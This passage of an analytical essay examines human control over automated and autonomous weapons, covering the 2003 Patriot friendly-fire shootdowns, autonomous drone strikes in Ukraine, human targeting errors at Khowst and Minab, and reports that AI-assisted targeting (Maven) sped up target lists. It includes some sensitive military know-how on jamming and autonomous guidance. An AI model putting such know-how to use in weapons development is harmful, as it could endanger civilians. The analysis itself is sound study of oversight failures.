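### How Patriot classified two aircraft as missiles

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles aimed at their radars.

A Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry, whose findings are summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the error began with the software's criteria for identifying a missile. Patriot classifies a threat partly by how it flies and whether it answers an IFF query. The criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were so broad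 that a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew's screen then showed an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning had alerted the airmen. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

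Another unit might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters, though its crew still made the decision to fire.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired under the rules of engagement. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

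The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its use. The others were the transponder fault, poor planning of aircraft routes and misleading instructions to aircrew. US Central Command also investigated and, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and an air-defence system needs another way to recognise the affected aircraft.

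After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, this arrangement led directly to the second shooting.

On 2 April 2003, electromagnetic interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an attack. But he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In the last part of its flight, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CBS News reported that he had been on a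 bombing run near Karbala.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley thinks instead that the system was tracking no real object and the interceptor hit the jet because it was in the way. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a journalist travelling with another Patriot unit also described operators seeing nonexistent missiles on their screens. That makes Hawley's version credible, though it does not prove what happened on 2 April. In both versions, three groups of people accepted that a missile was coming.

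The officer at headquarters could have saved White by switching the batteries to the mode that requires approval, or by asking for confirmation before making the launchers ready. An operator could also have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the headquarters officer for not intervening. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence that the track was not a missile looked much clearer afterwards than at the time.

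### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and found that it had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the interceptions clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage.

The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units shared much less information than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Over 30 days there were nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition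 flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

This is the same problem as the 200 vehicles in the previous section, on a larger scale. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. A crew that looked only at that figure could reasonably trust the system. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so about 18% of them hit a friendly aircraft. Once the screen shows a missile, this second figure is more relevant because it measures how often the decision to fire was wrong, though 11 engagements allow only a rough estimate.

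The board also mentioned a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. It recommended fixing the IFF system, improving the exchange of information and giving operators more control over the battery's main actions.

### Crews trained to trust the system

Hawley had expected accidents of this kind. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on Army air-defence systems for more than 35 years. By his account, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else up there could be mistaken for a warhead, and in a nuclear war the Army would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

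Early studies, including some by Hawley, indicated that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft because its rules could not handle ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was to leave that mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Scud missiles were too fast for Patriot's other, slower mode. After the war, the Army was proud of Patriot and began to rely on automation without asking enough about its errors. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. He says the Army then shortened training and used less experienced crews.

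After the 2003 shootings, a general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. They lose track of the situation because they are not handling it themselves, and then need time to understand it when something goes wrong. Patriot training made this worse by concentrating on drills with set answers, so crews practised following the system's recommendations much more than questioning them.

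Hawley's warnings had gone unheeded, which may have shaped his account, and he does not present a controlled comparison of trained and untrained crews. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also reached his central conclusion that the Army had taught crews to trust the software.

Hawley also accepts that automation is necessary in some situations. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, an operator who insists on checking every target could let one through. He proposes using hard cases and long practice to teach crews when the system is likely to be wrong. By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of decisions to fire, and trainees were learning how to question a classification, but Hawley thought training was still too short. In tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

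### Whether supervision amounted to control

In all three attacks a person's action led to the launch, but that person lacked something that control requires. Rogers had full authority and a few minutes to decide, but he received false information. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but had little evidence beyond the machine's label and a silent transponder. The officer in the F/A-18 case had authority over the launchers but did not understand that his order would fire one.

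Automation bias fits the Patriot cases much better than the Vincennes case. The ship's crew trusted one another and overlooked the machine's correct data. Requiring a person to approve every attack would not have prevented that shooting, because a person did approve it. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues from this kind of evidence, including errors by ground troops, that human control over the final decision to fire is a weak safeguard. It prefers to spread human judgment across the process, from planning to attack.

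The Tornado case supports that view. Before the war, somebody could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as a missile in Iraq. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, and the Army could have barred any battery without its communications equipment from firing in self-defence. There was time to debate these measures, and none required anyone to second-guess a computer within a minute. But preparation cannot entirely replace the final decision to fire. Nobody could plan for the particular transponder fault, and a crew with better information might still have noticed that the supposed missile was flying like a returning jet.

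The need for speed is a convincing argument for automatic mode when a missile is really on its way and there are too many targets for people to handle, but it does not justify keeping a battery in that mode for a month in which enemy missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common. Restraint in air defence therefore depends heavily on which mode is chosen and who may change it as conditions change.

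Similar faults have appeared since. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the 1988 and 2003 cases alongside the loss of two more airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. In the Tehran case, which killed 176 people, Iran's inquiry found that a crew had not realigned its radar after moving the battery, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command and fired without permission. Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, reported that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser had mistaken the returning jet for an incoming missile. Both of the jet's crew ejected safely. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group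 and a crew that did not challenge the captain's mistaken picture forcefully enough.

Commanders can also reduce such errors by requiring the battery to get outside approval before it fires. After the second Patriot shooting in 2003, the US Air Force required its own approval for every launch, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign. Hawley points out that approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and that the troops were lucky Iraq fired no more of them.

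## Two drone attacks without an operator: Bakhmut in 2024 and Zaporizhzhia in 2026

In each of the air-defence attacks, somebody could have stopped the launch or aborted the missile. In two drone attacks in Ukraine, apparently nobody could intervene once the drones were on their way. Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024, and a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The only source for the Bakhmut attack is one man's account. There is physical evidence of the Zaporizhzhia attack, though most of it comes from one side in the war.

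An older claim comes from a United Nations panel of experts, which reported in 2021 that forces allied to the Libyan government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, against retreating troops the year before. The panel described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, or how it knew which mode the crews had used. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Although the report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, it is weak evidence that the drone chose its own targets there.

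### One man's account of the Bakhmut test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer who now runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described the Bakhmut test to New Scientist in June 2026 at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. He said it had happened only once, two years earlier.

According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the operation used ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which their software searched a set area for targets. Nobody could watch or recall them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection or video, and that "everything it sees will be killed".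 The Ukrainians later inspected the area with piloted drones and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Two months after the interview, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* still described Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence. He may well know what happened, but PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his current company did not take part in the test. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

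A Ukrainian commander said that his drone pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. This does not contradict Kokhanovskyy, because one commander's current practice is weak evidence about a single test two years earlier.

Even if the account is accurate, the result is hard to interpret. Ten drones killed a couple of soldiers and hit a truck, but nobody has published what each drone did. Some may have found nothing, and several may have hit the same truck. The software may have recognised the soldiers as people and attacked them, or recognised only the truck and killed soldiers who were in or beside it. The difference matters because, as dev.ua points out, reports from 2023 already described Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles by themselves. Piloted drones arriving afterwards could confirm that people were dead, but probably not whether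 any of them had been wounded or trying to surrender when they were attacked.

InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that it is unclear how well the quadcopters chose and hit targets compared with human pilots. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred from the lack of a follow-up that the test had shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. Kokhanovskyy attributes the lack of a follow-up to legal restrictions. Without results from the test, we can't tell which explanation is right.

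### What Ukrainian policy allows

Ukraine restricts autonomous weapons, but accounts of the rules differ. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. In the same article, the outlet found no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Defence-industry sources cited by dev.ua describe a narrower ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack on enemy personnel. Under that ban, a drone might be allowed to attack a truck without human approval, even though a driver could be inside.

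Guidelines in Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) cite a Ukrainian military doctrine of January 2024 whose definition of unmanned systems includes machines able to act autonomously. The guidelines' definition of an autonomous unmanned system closely matches the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Neither the doctrine's definition nor the guidelines' authorises an attack without human approval.

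Ukraine gives software more freedom when the target is another drone. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* describes the Octopus, an interceptor designed to destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. The argument from speed is the same as for Aegis and Patriot, but stronger here because the target has nobody on board. A mistaken interception might destroy a friendly drone or drop debris on a street, but it would not usually be an attack on a person. The Cipher Brief adds that full autonomy remains rare and most systems keep an operator in or on the loop.

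The case for keeping human control is partly practical. An analyst of Ukraine's military AI told GZERO Media that such control was "more like a safety measure" and mentioned software that had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Someone noticed the error, and no one died. At Bakhmut, no one could have caught such an error after launch, so the planners would have had to keep every Ukrainian soldier out of the search area.

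Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "human in the loop" is an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. The Patriot cases support his concern about pressure, but the case of the misidentified Ukrainian soldier is a counterexample.

Ukraine may be loosening its official policy. Other officials at the London event said the government was discussing the restrictions with defence companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports no known deaths from those tests. It is unclear whether Ukraine treats the tests as exceptions to its ban or thinks the ban does not cover them.

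Some manufacturers are more cautious. Ачкасова (2026), in *Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі*, quotes one asking who would be responsible if a child died, a question the law has not settled either. She found no sign that Ukraine was using such drones on a large scale, which she attributes to their makers considering the risk too high for now.

### The attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced, fixed-wing Russian drone. According to Ukrainian officials, Russia began testing AI-guided versions over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August described how one of them killed three people.

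Russian operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station. According to the findings summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was then meant to choose the exact point of impact. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

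Ukrainian drone experts, military officers and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others on the city. They gave several arguments that the drone had no operator, some stronger than others.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas for a control link | Nobody was steering by radio | A pilot could steer through a fibre-optic cable, or the drone could follow a fixed route |
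| No radio signals from any of about six drones in the group | Nobody was receiving video by radio | The same two alternatives |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robotics | The drone could process camera images on board | The computer might only have handled navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by camera | How it chose a target |
| Readable code listing the objects to attack | The software could select a target | Whether it had selected one before the crash |

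The code is the most important evidence because it makes a fixed route unlikely. Investigators could read it because the module was not encrypted. A fibre-optic drone would normally leave a cable and a spool, but the published accounts mention neither.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module in each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. The company denied selling the modules in Russia but said they were widely available from resellers. Meduza notes that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The public depends on Ukrainian officials for information about that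 drone and the contents of the code, and those officials have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians.

Their account is still credible because Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. The account is much better evidence than one interview about Bakhmut, although an independent examination of the code would make it stronger.

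Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her statement is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's claim, which is about soldiers and a Ukrainian weapon.

### What went wrong at Zaporizhzhia

People decided to attack a petrol station in the city and to have the drone look for propane tanks, and software then picked the tank. That is a narrower role for the machine than Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, suggested when he said of the attack that "machines are making decisions to strike".

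The choice of target was probably the most dangerous decision. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, unless, for example, an army refuels there. If the attack had gone as planned, the drone would have exploded among tanks of flammable gas beside an apartment building and might have killed more people than the crash did. A piloted drone sent to the same tanks would have created most of the same danger.

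The attack may also have been part of a pattern. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026), the mayor, Ihor Terekhov, counted 15 strikes on 11 petrol stations in a week in the spring of 2026. He said that Russia had used the V2U, another drone with AI, and had programmed it specifically to hit petrol stations, which would mean that the drones hit the kind of target they were meant to hit. His count is more reliable than his claim about the software, because city officials can see which stations burned.

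Nothing in the published evidence suggests that the classifier mistook people for propane tanks. The drone may have identified a tank correctly and crashed on the way to it, or crashed before identifying anything. The deaths therefore provide no estimate of how often the software mislabels objects. They also do not show that it identifies objects correctly, because the drone never reached the petrol station.

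What failed was navigation. The drone had images of the ground to keep it on course, but a picture from above may not show how tall a building is. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop and hover either, so it has to climb over an obstacle or turn in time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a block 27 metres high stands 50 metres in front of a tank. To pass over the roof and still hit the tank, the drone must dive at an angle of at least

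arctan(27/50) ≈ 28°

If the block is 100 metres from the tank, an approach angle of about 15° is enough to clear it. A drone approaching at 20° would hit the first building and clear the second, even if the software were the same and had identified the tank correctly. The cause could have been a route that was too low, a late turn, wind or a mechanical fault. Pilots crash drones into buildings too, so the accident alone does not show that software navigates worse than people.

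Nobody could abort the attack. A pilot with working video might have seen the wall and pulled up or steered towards empty ground. But this would have taken quick reactions, and video often breaks up when a drone drops behind buildings. The pilot would also have needed to care about the people below. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on live video.

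Better navigation software might have prevented these deaths, but the drone would then have carried its explosive to the propane tanks. An operator might have prevented both the crash and the attack. Choosing a different target was the surest way to protect the people near the petrol station, and that choice did not depend on the drone's software.

### How jamming encourages autonomy

Both sides have a strong military reason to remove the operator. An ordinary attack drone needs one radio link to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer disrupts these links by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target has a large advantage over a pilot far behind the front.

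Suppose the jammer and the pilot transmit at equal power with similar antennas. If the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the jammer's signal arrives

(10,000/500)² = 400

times as strong as the pilot's. The pilot is therefore likely to lose control close to the target, which is also where a last look would be most useful.

The first remedy for signal loss was to automate only the end of the flight. The dev.ua article *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* explains that a pilot chooses the target and software guides the drone to it if the signal fails. According to Meduza, this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale until recently. A person still decides to attack, but nobody can reverse that decision once the signal is lost.

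This remedy works only if the pilot can identify the target before the jamming takes effect, and a small drone's camera may not show it clearly at 500 metres. If the jammer's range is longer than the camera's useful range, the link fails before the pilot can choose a target. An armed force can then give up the attack, find another way to keep the link or let the software choose.

An enemy cannot jam a drone that has no radio. The drone also sends no signals for a defender to pick up, so it may be harder to find, although its noise and heat can still give it away. Stepanenko lists other advantages, including less dependence on trained operators and faster decisions. The necessary computer costs only a few hundred dollars. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, says it is only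 a matter of time before Russia adds AI to its larger, long-range Shahed drones.

Each side's jammers make autonomous drones more useful to the other, and if only one side banned them, it would be at a military disadvantage. This helps explain why Ukraine might keep requiring human approval while testing weapons that could operate without it.

But jamming does not force anyone to give up all control. A fibre-optic cable carries commands and video without radio, although its weight and length limit the drone's range, and it can snag or break. A drone could also carry a receive-only radio that accepts only an encrypted order to abort. An enemy could still block that order near the target, but a commander might have several minutes to send it before then. The radio would add a little cost and weight, and the Molniyas had no antenna at all, which suggests that their designers did not think it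 worth adding.

### What restraint remained after launch

At Bakhmut, the commander could show restraint by choosing the time and place. A small search area with no civilians in it would have removed much of the danger. Most residents had left that part of the front by 2024, though a few hundred people were still living in Chasiv Yar that spring. The exact search area is not public, so nobody outside the operation can judge how carefully the planners chose it.

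Their information was also at least ten minutes old when the search began. In that time a Ukrainian patrol could have lost its way and entered the area, or a Russian soldier could have decided to surrender. According to Kokhanovskyy, the drones had no instruction to spare anyone they recognised. Even if the operators had received new information, they had no way to send it to the drones.

The Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for one type of object at one address, whereas the quadcopters could attack anything they recognised in a whole area. The narrower mission still killed civilians, mainly because it took place in a city. A commander who limits what the software can attack shows little restraint if every permitted target is surrounded by people.

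The Molniya flew in a group of about six. A pilot with a link to the drones can call off a second attack if the first one succeeded or went badly. These drones had no link, so nobody could have told the others to turn back if the first had destroyed the tanks or if ambulances had arrived after the first explosion.

A programmer can build some restraint into the weapon. A drone could shut down after a fixed time, refuse to leave a set area or head for open ground if it loses sight of its target. ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026) lists "person" among the categories that such recognition systems can learn, so a drone that looks for propane tanks could also look for people beside them and turn away if it found any. It would miss people behind walls, but it might detect a crowd on a forecourt. Such a rule is only useful to a force that wants to spare those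 people, and the choice of a petrol station beside an apartment building gives little reason to think that this one did.

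## Errors when people decide: Khowst in 2009 and Minab in 2026

People also attack the wrong target when they make the decision themselves, although the case for keeping a person in control rests on the hope that the person will catch mistakes a machine would miss. In 2009 an American officer in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan authorised his men to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and they wounded two Rangers. In 2026 an American attack on the Iranian town of Minab hit a primary school and killed more than 100 children.

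### Khowst: when every report agrees

The officer at Khowst was Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader who doubts that software can judge what a child by a road is doing. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. Their fire wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

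Several reports that agree are only as convincing as they are independent. Suppose that enemy fighters and friendly troops are equally likely to be at a certain spot, and that each report of the enemy is four times as likely if the enemy really is there. Three independent reports raise the odds to

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

which is a probability of about 98%. If the second and third observers are only reacting to the same movement as the first, the odds stay near 4 to 1, or 80%. For an attack that would do nine times as much harm if wrong as good if right, the threshold is 90%, so the commander should fire in one case and hold fire in the other. Both cases sound the same over the radio. At Khowst the intercepts had led the platoon to expect an enemy close by, and this may have affected what the snipers and gunners thought they saw.

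Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He wants machines to inform the decision to kill but not make it. He argues that software compares pixels with learned patterns and produces probabilities, while soldiers infer intent and weigh the context. He does not expect more data or computing power to remove that difference.

Khowst supports the first half of his position much better than the second. An experienced officer with good information made the wrong decision, which is a reason to give officers better tools but not evidence that software would have decided worse. An officer did take responsibility, which matters for discipline and for learning from the mistake, but it did not protect the two Rangers.

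Ramos's exception for uncluttered settings also covers structured airspace, but the downing of Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns show that such airspace can contain airliners and friendly jets. The exception would be safer if it depended on who is in the area at the time, rather than on whether the area is land, sea or air.

### CNA's study of real incidents

Mistakes like the one at Khowst were common. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%. The study describes six incidents to show how such errors happen. In five of them, troops or pilots chose the target themselves, and the sixth was the Patriot attack on the Navy F/A-18.

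| Incident | What the attackers believed | Who was there | What might have corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunar, Afghanistan, May 2011 | Four men were improving a fighting position, one with a weapon on his back | Children cutting grass with sickles; one girl killed, four people wounded | A closer look, since the girls had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass |
| Afghanistan, February 2010 | A man climbing out of a ditch was armed | A local farmer, killed by a sniper | Afghan police beside the snipers, who realised only afterwards that he was a farmer |
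| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, February 2010 | Three vehicles were carrying fighters to attack American troops | Civilians, including women and children; 23 casualties | Image analysts had reported children, but the ground troops never heard this |
| Basra, Iraq, March 2003 | Something orange on a convoy was a rocket | British soldiers; one killed, four wounded | The pilots suspected a friendly marker and asked, but their controller said no friendly forces were near |
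| Nasiriyah, Iraq, March 2003 | No friendly troops were north of a bridge | A company of US Marines; at least 10 killed | The company that called in the aircraft did not know where the other one was |

In most of these cases, somebody had the missing information or could have supplied it, but it did not reach the person who decided to attack. A second person approving the attack from the same incomplete information would probably have made the same mistake. CNA therefore wants human control to span the whole targeting process, and wants governments to judge a weapon by how many mistaken attacks it causes as well as by whether a person fires it.

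Its best evidence is what happened in Afghanistan after May 2009, when an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, changed how the NATO force planned its operations. Planners put snipers in position beforehand so troops would have less need to call for artillery or bombs. They also used surveillance to learn an area's "pattern of life", meaning what people there normally do, so soldiers would be less likely to mistake farming for an ambush. Troops then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Over time the force killed and injured fewer civilians, with no apparent harm to its missions and no increase in its own casualties.

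Knott's view that restraint need not endanger troops has firmer support here than in the cases he used. This is still not a controlled comparison, because the fighting and the size of the force were changing at the same time.

CNA's study chose incidents that had gone wrong, so it cannot measure how often a soldier's final check prevented a mistaken attack or show that the check is worthless. Even the Uruzgan case gives some reason to value it. After the first missiles hit, the helicopter pilots saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear. They stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties.

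### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly partisan account, the local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media had earlier reported totals of 175 or more. All these figures come from Iranian authorities.

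The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base beside the school, and satellite images indicated that a precision strike had damaged the school around the same time. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The Associated Press reconstruction *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) also attributes the attack to at least one American missile. It noted in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings.

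The Pentagon's conclusions are known only through leaks. In March, officials described a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a fuller investigation under a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign. The general submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by mid-October. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that it would remain unpublished until after the November elections.

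### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images examined by the Washington Post show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016 (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, Washington Post account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database of possible targets did not reflect these changes. Each entry has an agency responsible for updating it, but the people the Post interviewed were not sure which agency was responsible for this one.

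They also disagreed about what the attackers thought the building was. One said the list described it as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the attackers had mistaken the school for it.

People apparently had several chances to correct the entry. A letter on Senator Kaine's website cites reports that an analyst questioned the description as early as 2019 but that officials kept approving the school as a military target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's account of the weeks before the war, in which three anonymous sources said that the targeting software displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but nobody transferred its findings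 to the target database.

These are allegations, although they fit the leaked preliminary finding and the satellite images. A standard review of all the intelligence could have tested them. But Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that nobody had ordered one by early July. An American official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

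Watching the site would probably have exposed the error, because children arrive at a school in the morning and leave together later in the day. A few days' delay would not have lost the target, since a building cannot move. If commanders feared losing the surprise of a first-day attack, that was a reason to check the list earlier or to leave doubtful entries for the second week.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the leaks. According to Crust News, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the attackers could easily have recognised the school and their failure to correct the old entry was worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the report. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

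### The part that AI played

The Americans planned the campaign with Maven, the targeting system whose accuracy fell sharply in bad weather in the earlier tests. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also reported that the American version runs partly on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven also identified the unit best placed to attack and proposed how to carry out the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

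None of this shows that Maven chose the school. A former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on an older list, since American planners had prepared for war with Iran for decades. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably ordinary human error, but in October Bloomberg reported that the unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. If that is accurate, AI did contribute, though Crust News, in its brief summary, does not explain what people relied on it to do.

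The most plausible explanation is that AI helped to produce targets faster than people could check them. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older entries may not have been rechecked at that speed. Maven may also have ranked the old entry alongside newer ones, which could have made it look equally reliable, but no published evidence confirms this.

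People who might be expected to know more could not settle the question either. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approved each attack. Amnesty International USA cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

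A similar error happened in 1999, long before such software existed. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location and that no stage of the review caught the mistake.

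*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how much human control such weapons need, treats the embassy strike as an attack that should have involved little uncertainty, because the intended target was known and could not move. It contrasts this with an attack over northern Iraq in 1994, when American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters and one investigation counted 130 human errors. The article argues that autonomous weapons are not yet suitable for attacks as uncertain as the helicopter attack. The distinction is useful, but a fixed target is only certain if the database is right. Given the same coordinates, an autonomous missile would also have hit the embassy, and it would have hit the school at Minab unless its software could recognise a playground and turn away.

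### Experiments on automation bias

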